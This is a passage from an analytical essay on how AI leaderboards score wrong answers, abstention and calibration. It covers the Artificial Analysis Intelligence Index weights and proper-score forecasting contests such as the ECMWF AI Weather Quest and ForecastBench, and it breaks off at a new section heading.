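Scores that penalize wrong answers are easy to calculate, but few prominent leaderboards use them. Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine tests that other researchers wrote, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each rank systems on a single test. Nine of the ten different tests used across the four leaderboards gave virtually no credit for answering "I don't know".

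The exception was WildBench, in which a model replies to messages from real users and another model grades the replies out of 10. Under the grading instructions, "I don't know" would probably get only 3 or 4 points, the score for a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues chose influential leaderboards, so their survey doesn't describe tests in general. HELM, a Stanford project, has hundreds of evaluations, some of which reward admitting ignorance. One question in its safety collection describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But developers mostly advertise results on the kind of test the survey covered. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included SWE-bench and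 HLE, for example, and OpenAI has published results on both.

HELM's history suggests that measuring calibration isn't enough to make it prominent. When Stanford researchers introduced HELM in 2022, calibration was one of seven qualities they measured, alongside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. By 2025, the first leaderboard on HELM's website was Capabilities, which compared 22 models on five tests. In choosing the tests, its organizers considered whether the leading models had already mastered them, how recent they were, and their quality, judged by clarity, adoption and reproducibility. None of these criteria favours tests that reward models for expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues attribute the use of short leaderboards to limits on cost and attention. That is plausible, since few readers will study seven measures for each of dozens of tests, and accuracy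 is the one almost everyone wants to see.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A more recent example, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations into one score out of 100. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, developers and business customers watch the firm's rankings closely. The table shows the weights in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

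| Evaluation | What earns points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business documents prepared from large collections of files | 15% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing tasks | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software and system administration tasks | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows that span several applications | 5% |
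| CritPt v2 | Correct answers to hard physics problems | 10% |
| HLE-Diamond | Correct answers to academic questions | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Correct answers to factual questions | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining instead of answering wrongly | 5% |

The first five evaluations grade completed tasks and together account for 60% of the index. Another 35% depends on correct answers, which leaves 5% for avoiding wrong guesses.

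That share used to be slightly larger. When AA-Omniscience entered the index with version 4.0 in January 2026, accuracy and non-hallucination each had a weight of 6.25%. Artificial Analysis changed the weights to 8% and 4% in June, and to 10% and 5% in September. Accuracy on this test has therefore counted twice as much as non-hallucination since June.

The current index weights reward caution less than the January weights did. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a "hallucination rate" of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Under the January weights, AA-Omniscience contributed 4.1 index points to Gemini's total and 5.3 to Claude's. The current weights would give them 6.0 and 6.4, which would cut Claude's advantage by two-thirds.

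### What a 5% weight does

Even a 5% weight on non-hallucination is enough to reverse the incentive to guess on AA-Omniscience. Suppose a model confidently and correctly answers 60 questions out of 100 and is unsure of the other 40. If it declines those 40, it earns 6 points for accuracy and the full 5 for non-hallucination, a total of 11. If it guesses all 40 and gets four right, its accuracy rises to 64%, which is worth 6.4 points. But the 36 questions it didn't get right are now all wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100% and it earns nothing for non-hallucination, leaving its total at 6.4. If only accuracy counted, guessing would score higher than declining, 6.4 to 6.0.

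A difference of 4.6 points is large for this index. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, Artificial Analysis said it led every other developer's best model by nearly 5 points.

The incentive can also be too strong. The table also includes three cases where the model's answers to the 40 doubtful questions are 90% likely to be right.

| Chance of being right on the 40 | Number it answers | Total right | Total wrong | Index points |
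|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 60 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 10% | 40 | 64 | 36 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 0 | 60 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 30 | 87 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 40 | 96 | 4 | 9.6 |

A model with 96 right answers and 4 wrong ones scores lower than one that answers 60 questions and declines the rest. Hardly any users would agree with that ranking. The model scores best by answering about three-quarters of the doubtful questions and declining the others, even though its confidence is the same for all of them.

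The distortion comes from the denominator of the hallucination rate, which counts only the questions a model didn't get right. When a model has 60 right answers out of 100, one wrong answer lowers its score by 0.125 points. When it has 90 right, one wrong answer lowers its score by 0.5 points, while a right answer still adds only about 0.1. The distortion will therefore grow as models learn more facts. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score for the same test, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which doesn't have this fault. It would give the model with 96 right answers a score of 92 and the one that declined 40 questions a score of 60. The firm may have preferred the two components because they run from 0 to 100 like most of the other scores in the index, but that is a guess.

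None of this affects the other 85% of the index. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent earns credit for a task only if its solution passes every test, so an agent that admits it can't do the task gets the same zero as one that submits a faulty solution. AutomationBench-AA discourages some harmful errors, because an agent that breaks something it should have left alone loses all its credit for the task, but an agent that stops before completing any objective also gets zero. In AA-Briefcase, an agent can abandon a task it considers impossible, but it is instructed not to do so just because the task is difficult. A developer could train a model to decline factual questions it can't answer and leave its behaviour on tasks unchanged.

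The index can also put a model first even if it often guesses. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had the best accuracy and the best net score on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th on non-hallucination. Sebastian Raschka uses the index as a general performance reference in an online gallery of 110 model designs. His cards show the total and, where available, scores for four broad categories, one of which combines both AA-Omniscience components with HLE-Diamond. Raschka describes the index as a broad check, which is a reasonable use, but neither the total nor the category scores show a model's tendency to guess.

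### Where developers report abstention

Developers publish figures on abstention, but usually not in the tables they use to advertise a model. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares five models on 14 benchmarks, including coding, office work, robotics, protein design and reading charts. None of them measures abstention or calibration. The table gives Fable 5.2's score on HLE, 74.2% with tools, but not its calibration error. The page's text does advertise related qualities, describing the model as checking its own work and flagging results that don't reproduce.

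Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also emphasizes finished work. It begins with a list of achievements during testing, including software migrations, three working electronic devices, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours.

Anthropic reports abstention in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. According to the summary, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to references. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

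This result appears under alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The section on factual hallucinations starts on page 122, before the capabilities chapter on page 166, and the contents list has no heading for calibration. The next card seems to be arranged similarly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through it by section number and places honesty at 6.5.5, in the alignment chapter. He also quotes a passage on biological risks that describes Mythos 5.2 as poorly calibrated about how novel its ideas are. This criticism comes from an exercise with human experts and has no score attached, so it can't be used to rank models.

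Treating abstention as a matter of honesty is reasonable, because a model that invents an answer misleads its user. Abstention is also a skill, because the model has to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A buyer who reads only the capabilities chapter would miss the section on hallucinations.

OpenAI's practice looks similar, at least for its 2025 models. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's system cards for o4-mini's high error rate on SimpleQA and GPT-5-mini's much lower one, so the company had published enough to compare wrong answers as well as right ones. For Google, they point to the Gemini 3 announcement, which used accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, although they say the test wasn't intended to be used this way. One announcement doesn't establish what Google usually does, but SimpleQA's standard grading separates wrong answers from declined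 ones, so accuracy isn't the only figure it provides.

### Explanations for the pattern

Researchers have barely studied why measures of uncertainty remain marginal, as the 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate* notes. The preprint also quotes a Stanford report's statement that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Several explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

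One explanation is that pass-or-fail results are easy to check and explain. A program can run a software test thousands of times without a human judge, and "solved 70% of the tasks" is easy to understand. There is some documentary support for this, since HELM's organizers listed clarity and reproducibility among their criteria. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because AA-Briefcase has one of the largest weights in the Intelligence Index and its grading is complicated. Artificial Analysis draws judges from panels of three AI models, has them compare pairs of submissions, and converts the results into a chess-style rating. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer is trivial by comparison, once a grader has identified the wrong answers. The need for easy checking explains why tests have clear right answers, but not why they score a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

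Many commercial systems also don't expose their internal probabilities, but this explains less than it seems to, because a model can abstain without giving a probability and an examiner can ask for a confidence level. Artificial Analysis already asks for one with every answer in its HLE-Diamond evaluation, following the exam's official instructions, but its index counts only whether the answer is right. The firm could calculate a Brier score from the responses it already collects. Stated confidence depends somewhat on how the examiner asks, but using the same wording for every model is a better response than discarding the figures.

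**Choosing the penalty.** A more serious obstacle is that someone must decide how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. The SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience results showed that the choice of penalty can change which model comes first, so a leaderboard operator who sets one can expect complaints from those whose models rank lower as a result.

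Accuracy sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero, which avoids the argument over its size but contradicts OpenAI's ranking. Hardly anyone would defend a zero penalty for factual questions, and people who disagree about whether it should be 0.5 or 5 can still agree that it shouldn't be zero. The difficulty of choosing a penalty therefore explains why no standard one has emerged better than it justifies having no penalty.

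A penalty of zero is easier to defend for tasks. When Jackson and colleagues' benchmark was announced, Artificial Analysis wrote that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new software features. This is a reason to penalize errors in a knowledge test and not elsewhere. If a programmer can run the tests and discard a bad repair in a minute, an agent that gives up too early is more annoying than one that tries and fails. But scoring stated confidence doesn't discourage attempts. An agent could submit its repair and say the repair has a 30% chance of working. It would still get credit for a success, and the programmer would know to check the repair closely.

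Calibration may also seem minor because a company can often improve it after training by relabelling the model's confidence levels, as Estienne and colleagues did with their image classifier. Someone who sees calibration as a final adjustment might reasonably rank models by their knowledge, which is harder to add later.

However, relabelling doesn't repair poor discrimination, and an ordinary chatbot user has no past cases to base it on. This explanation is the most speculative of the group. It doesn't appear in HELM's criteria for selecting tests, and it would justify leaving out calibration error more than leaving out a Brier score or a penalty for wrong answers, since those two also reward discrimination.

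The recent emphasis on task success probably has more to do with what buyers want. VentureBeat described version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index as a move towards the kind of work that people are paid to do. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis changed the weights again, with the stated aim of putting more emphasis on agentic tasks, and cut the weight of non-hallucination from 6.25% to 4%. But it also raised the weight of accuracy on the same test, so a shift towards agents doesn't fully explain the change. Anthropic's choice of launch examples also suggests that it expects customers to care most about completed projects.

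None of this is direct evidence of what buyers want. Firms that sell or rank models have reasons to emphasize finished work, and buyers may ask for task success partly because it is the figure they see. VentureBeat also identifies hallucination as a persistent concern for businesses, especially in healthcare, finance and law. Even customers who care only about results have reason to want confidence estimates. Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2 by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one of the same length. A customer who knew a task had a 20% chance of success might not start it.

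A headline figure can account for errors where they are especially harmful. Artificial Analysis runs a separate benchmark of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, whose headline figure gives a task a score of zero if the document contains a single material hallucination, however good the rest is. The figure gives no credit for abstaining, and the benchmark isn't part of the Intelligence Index, but it suggests that a measure of task success can also penalize false statements.

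Habit may contribute too. Wide use was one criterion for including a test in HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave popular tests an advantage. Three of the ten tests in the survey by Kalai and colleagues appeared on both leaderboards. But habit can't explain much about the Intelligence Index, because between January and November 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped, replaced or revised all ten of the evaluations in version 4.0. Most of the replacements also reward only success.

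Developers choose which results to advertise, and a method that reduces false answers can lower accuracy, the most familiar metric. Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this on SimpleQA. In their method, a model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. It gives the first answer if they are and declines to answer otherwise. The table shows the results when the model wasn't told how errors would be scored.

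| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with the check | Net score, original | Net score, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

Every model's net score improved, but its accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer that adopted the check would look worse in an accuracy table, even if its users were better off. The experiment, which Kalai and colleagues call stylized, shows that an incentive to reject such a method exists for models from four developers, but not that any company has rejected one for this reason.

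Accuracy therefore partly reflects a model's willingness to guess as well as its knowledge. In the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% and o4-mini scored 20.6%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers would not be penalized and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it declined more questions rather than because it knew less.

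Selective advertising explains the tables in announcements well, but it doesn't explain why independent leaderboards make similar choices. It also doesn't fit everything developers do. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1's lower rate of abstention in the summary of its system card, and three of the four researchers who wrote the most prominent criticism of accuracy-based rankings worked at OpenAI. A developer that thinks the usual headline figure is bad could still lose customers by being the first to drop it. An independent leaderboard has more freedom to change because it can apply the new score to every model at once.

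## Forecasting leaderboards that rank by a proper score

Meteorologists have scored probability forecasts since Brier's time, and they routinely rank competing systems by such scores. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a contest of this kind for AI, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025. Each week, teams submit forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world for three and four weeks ahead, a range at which ordinary weather simulations lose much of their accuracy.

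For each place and time of year, the organizers use 20 years of records to set four boundaries that divide past weeks into five equally common ranges (from coldest to warmest, for example). Each team gives a probability for every range. The baseline is climatology, a forecast based only on the historical record, which assigns 20% to each range.

The headline metric is the ranked probability skill score, described in ECMWF's *Evaluation System*. Much as on ScoringBench, the scorer computes a Brier score for the forecast probability that the value will fall below each of four boundaries, then adds the scores. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's loss to climatology's loss.

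Suppose a forecast for one town gives 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% to the five ranges, from coldest to warmest. If the week falls in the warmest range, the forecast's loss is

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.70.

Climatology's loss is 1.20, so the skill score is 0.42. If the week falls in the coldest range, the forecast's loss is 1.90 and its skill score is −0.58. If the stated probabilities are exactly right, the forecast's average loss over many such weeks is 0.70, against 0.80 for climatology. That gives a skill score of 0.125, so even a useful, honest forecast at this range can score far below 1.

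For the final ranking, ECMWF adds up each team's losses and climatology's losses over all places and weeks, then divides the team's total by climatology's. If it instead averaged separate skill scores for each place and week, a forecaster who thought all five ranges equally likely would do best by giving the middle one 33% rather than 20%. Climatology has its smallest loss when the middle range occurs, so dividing by that loss would give those cases extra weight. Teams must also submit forecasts from the same model in all 13 weeks of a period, so they can't skip the difficult weeks.

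### Results of the weather contest

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology at both lead times between September and November 2025, and seven did so in the next three months. Across the two periods, 39 models qualified for the final rankings. A score of zero was therefore hard to beat, although anyone could get it by giving every range a 20% probability.

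The MicroDuet model came first at both lead times in both periods. It uses machine learning to correct the probabilities in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its developers write in MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest* that it has twice the skill of the ECMWF forecast with the usual corrections. Talib and colleagues found that it significantly outperformed ECMWF's simulation for all three variables, whereas the best purely data-driven model showed a clear advantage only for rainfall. ECMWF organizes the contest, supplies the simulation and enters its own AI models, but it publishes the scoring code, so other teams can check the results.

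This kind of leaderboard works for weather partly because each week brings outcomes from all over the globe. Neighbouring places have similar weather, so these outcomes aren't independent, but 13 weeks still provide far more evidence than a few dozen elections would. The outcomes are also clear, because ECMWF scores the forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather from observations.

The events are also of the same kind from week to week. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the usual ways of separating calibration from discrimination assume repeated events such as rain, and don't carry over easily to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons.

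Finally, many users of weather forecasts know roughly what their mistakes cost. Water managers use forecasts at this range to allocate supplies, and fire managers use them to prepare for bad seasons. A reservoir manager who can estimate the cost of releasing water needlessly and the cost of failing to release it before a flood can work out the probability at which to act, as the shipping manager did earlier. But the contest's score doesn't include any particular user's costs, and Talib and colleagues say that turning better scores into practical guidance remains a challenge.

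### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, applies similar scoring to questions about more varied events, on topics including politics, economics and sport. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, which uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due.

A new round of 500 yes-or-no questions begins every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices, records of political violence and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

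The institute maintains a baseline leaderboard for models without tools and a tournament leaderboard that allows web searches, extra training and combinations of models. On the tournament leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the market's current probability, which this section calls the price. A system's score is the equally weighted average of its results on the two types of question, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

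Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, so raw Brier scores would favour those that got easier ones. To adjust for difficulty on the tournament leaderboard's market questions, the institute takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to an event that the market puts at 90%, another gives 60% to an event that the market puts at 50%, and both events happen. The first has the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.16. But the market's scores were 0.01 and 0.25, so the adjusted scores are 0.03 and −0.09, and the second forecaster ranks higher.

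For dataset questions, which have no market price, the institute uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster term and a question term. A question on which everyone does badly counts as hard. The model works only if the forecasters are linked through shared questions, directly or through other forecasters.

In the institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's published data and code, cites this result and describes how the benchmark treats missing forecasts. A system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the software enters 50% for any it skips. If a system with an average Brier score of 0.08 skipped one question in 20, its score would worsen to 0.0885,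 a substantial change on a leaderboard where the top entries are often about 0.02 apart. A system gains nothing by skipping a question it has no information about, because it can do at least as well by answering 50% itself.

New systems appear on the tournament leaderboard 50 days after they submit their first forecasts, once enough questions have resolved. Before that, a preliminary leaderboard ranks them on dataset questions alone.

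### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the institute replaced the Brier score with the Brier Index as its headline metric to make the number easier to understand.

Suppose a forecaster misses by the same amount x on every question, giving probability 1 − x to events that happen and x to events that don't. Its Brier score is x², and the square root recovers x. Subtracting this from 1 makes higher scores better, and multiplying by 100 puts them on a familiar scale:

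Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier).

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The square root is 0.5, so the index is 50. Perfect forecasts score 100, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 0. Someone who gave 51% to the correct outcome every time would be on the right side of every question but score only 51, so the index isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly.

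Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, which isn't a proper score. However, the institute averages the Brier scores over all questions before taking the square root, and a lower average always gives a higher index, so converting to the index doesn't affect the ranking. The incentive to misreport also shrinks quickly as questions are added. In an example with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the report with the best expected index was very close to 70%.

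The index changes how large a gap looks. Lowering a Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point to the index, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. Progress that is linear on one scale is therefore curved on the other. In Kučinskas and colleagues' projection of when AI would catch up with the best human forecasters, changing only the scale moved the date from March to May 2027.

### Two years of results

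The human standard on ForecastBench is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They made their forecasts in July 2024 and scored clearly better than the best model at the time (p < 0.001).

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. GPT-4.5's score was 60% lower than it would have been had it always forecast 50%, and the superforecasters' was 68% lower. Several models had already overtaken the general public's median forecast, which had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

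The institute then admitted outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 two of these teams, xAI and Cassi AI, shared second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI averaged eight forecasts from an early version of Grok 4.20, while Cassi AI combined forecasts from several models. In March, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 70.6 and the two leading systems had 67.9.

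The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Tests of the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

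A p-value of 0.14 means that chance would produce a gap at least as large about one time in seven if the two were equally accurate, so the result establishes neither a difference nor parity. The case for parity is strongest for Cassi's system. The institute interprets the results as fitting parity better than an AI lead.

The human forecasts were two years old by then. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so even the October 2025 comparison depended on the difficulty adjustment and on other models that linked the two. The institute acknowledges this method becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

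Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a more direct comparison because it recruits human professionals every season to answer some of the same questions as the AI systems, and hides their forecasts from the systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. The professionals' team had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. These results don't depend on forecasts from 2024, and they support the institute's conclusion that the best systems are now close to the best people on questions of this kind.

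### Objections to the human comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, is the most persistent critic of ForecastBench. It has a financial interest in the outcome, but readers can check many of its objections against the benchmark's design.

One objection is that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and dataset questions, as Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026). A question about next month's share price resolves years before one about Mars in 2030. AI systems should do well on questions like the first, which have plenty of past data and an obvious base rate.

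Weighting the two types equally partly addresses this, because dataset questions can't dominate the overall score however many of them resolve. It doesn't help the preliminary leaderboard, which contains only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, and three had dropped below them by April. Equal weighting also doesn't correct the lean towards short horizons. A system could top the leaderboard without having shown that it can forecast five years ahead, and this will remain possible until long-range questions resolve.

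*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, also argues that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute had treated Cassi's lead on market questions as significant because such questions often require judgment about unusual events. The lead is less significant if many of them can be answered from historical data, such as past temperatures.

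The company also complains that the 2024 exercise didn't show superforecasters at their best. They worked largely alone, answered many questions under time pressure and had little chance to update their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas Good Judgment normally uses at least 16, who discuss their reasoning. This is a fair objection to any claim that AI has matched the best that organized human forecasting can do. But the median of eight forecasts cancels many individual errors, so it was a higher standard than a typical superforecaster working alone.

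### Copying the market price

A system can do well on market questions by repeating the price in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 had nearly done this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. This explained why it still led on market questions months after newer models had joined the leaderboard.

A proper score doesn't discourage copying the market price. A forecaster who trusts the market and knows nothing beyond the price should report it as their honest forecast. Cassi's system uses the price more deliberately. It first produces its own forecast, and if this differs greatly from the price, a language model reviews the disagreement and may adjust the forecast. That step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its gap to the superforecasters at the time. This is sensible for someone who wants the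 best available probability, but the system is useful to someone who can already see the market price only to the extent that it improves on that price.

Dominus compared forecasters with the market in August 2026, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The benchmark's adjusted score for a market question is the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, so a forecaster who matches the market scores zero. Dominus resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times to test whether the forecaster's average score differed reliably from zero. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

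The comparison is slightly harder on the systems than it appears, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the prompts contained a price from ten days earlier. On questions where both prices were known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077. A system that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score worse than the newer price, although a system with web access could look that price up.

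The table gives results for market questions. The last column is a skill score calculated from the Brier Index, with the newer price as its baseline, so zero means no improvement on that price.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Skill score against the market |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 | −2.25 |
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 | −2.06 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | −0.32 |
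| A copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 | −0.10 |
| A copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.22 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.29 |

The institute's own models did little better than always saying 50% when they weren't given the price. When given the price, they improved greatly but would have done better still by repeating it unchanged. A model's negative skill score shows that its forecasts were less accurate than the price it was given, but a reader who saw its index of 68 on the leaderboard might reasonably conclude that it had considerable forecasting ability.

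The superforecasters saw the prices too, so their lead over the market isn't due to different information in the prompt. The superforecasters and Cassi's system each beat the market in separate tests, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004, but neither result remained significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair because other people had singled out these two beforehand. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it ranked first on much the same data.

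Resemblance to the price doesn't prove that a system copied it. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would give a similar figure for those. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions as further evidence. An AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and according to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The US central bank makes only about eight of these decisions a year, so the test is weak evidence about accuracy, but the written reasoning is more direct evidence of how that system made its forecasts.

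### Choosing a baseline

What a skill score shows depends on its baseline. In the weather contest, a model that beats climatology has shown some ability to predict the coming weeks, but national weather services already have physics-based forecasts. ECMWF therefore also lists those forecasts on the leaderboard, unranked, so that readers can see whether an AI model improves on them. ForecastBench could likewise mark the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price, as Dominus recommends.

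The line would change how readers interpret the scores more than how they are ordered. ForecastBench already subtracts the market's error from every score on market questions, so its ranking on those questions is in effect a ranking against the market. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) similarly describes an edge over the market as the Brier score in another form.

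Such a score can also miss useful information. Suppose two events happen. The market gave them 90% and 50%, and a system gave them 50% and 90%. Both have a Brier score of 0.13, so the system's skill score against the market is zero, as it would be if the system had copied the market. But averaging the two forecasts gives 70% for each event and a Brier score of 0.09, while averaging the market with a copy of itself gains nothing. Finding out what a system adds therefore requires testing whether combining its forecast with the market price improves on the price alone. Vaticinus Research tried this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading language models added almost nothing, and larger models did no better, while the superforecasters added far more. It also found the measure too noisy to rank models. The paper dates from June 2026 and covers only the models themselves, so it doesn't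 rule out a contribution from elaborate systems such as Cassi's.

Scores relative to a baseline can also be more stable when the mix of questions changes. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were from 2024 and their average advantage over the market, measured as a plain difference in Brier points, stayed at 0.0173. The index fell because the benchmark converts that advantage into an index by adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, which had risen by 37%. A ratio such as the skill score in the table would have drifted too, because the same advantage is a smaller share of a larger error.

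The difference also depends somewhat on which questions a system is given. Dominus found that the average forecaster compares better with the market on questions where the price is near 50%, so a system that happened to get more of those would have an advantage. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' result.

### What changed for developers

Ranking by a proper score made developers work on the quality of their probabilities. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) lists calibration and fitting forecasts to the ranked probability skill score among the main difficulties contestants reported when ECMWF asked them. The most successful entry in the first half-year was a method for correcting probabilities. Its developers would have had less reason to build it under an accuracy ranking, which would have counted only the range to which each model gave the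 highest probability.

The evidence that the leaderboard improved existing models is weaker. Talib and colleagues took the rise from five to seven successful models as a sign that teams were refining their systems. ECMWF later looked separately at models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks and found that the number beating climatology had stayed fairly stable. Much of the growth came from new entrants, which the contest may have helped attract.

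Developers also learn slowly from a live leaderboard because they have to wait for real outcomes. FutureSearch, a company whose forecasting system ranked first among 163 in the Metaculus tournament at the time of its report, treats such rankings as the authoritative test but calls them the slowest feedback loop in AI. It did most of its development on questions that had already resolved. A developer can test a new prompt on such questions in hours, but has to make sure the answers don't leak into the system's searches or training data.

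These scores have not spread far beyond forecasting either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes ForecastBench among its benchmarks and uses the Brier Index to report results. But the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, described earlier, includes no forecasting evaluations, so a developer can lead that ranking without competing on ForecastBench.

A proper score also can't show how well a system forecasts on questions the leaderboard leaves out. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on conventional questions, but identifies other kinds on which their ability is uncertain. One kind is the conditional question, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse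 on them than on ordinary ones. Many of the conditions never occur, so a leaderboard can't score those forecasts. To get around this problem, the institute is using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what happens.

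## When a proper score stops rewarding honest forecasts

The proof that an honest report gets the best expected Brier or log score relies on three assumptions: the forecaster cares only about its expected score, its forecast can't affect the outcome, and it doesn't choose the questions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly stated in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. Most later work assumes this without stating it. A public leaderboard can break all three assumptions.

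### Competing for first place

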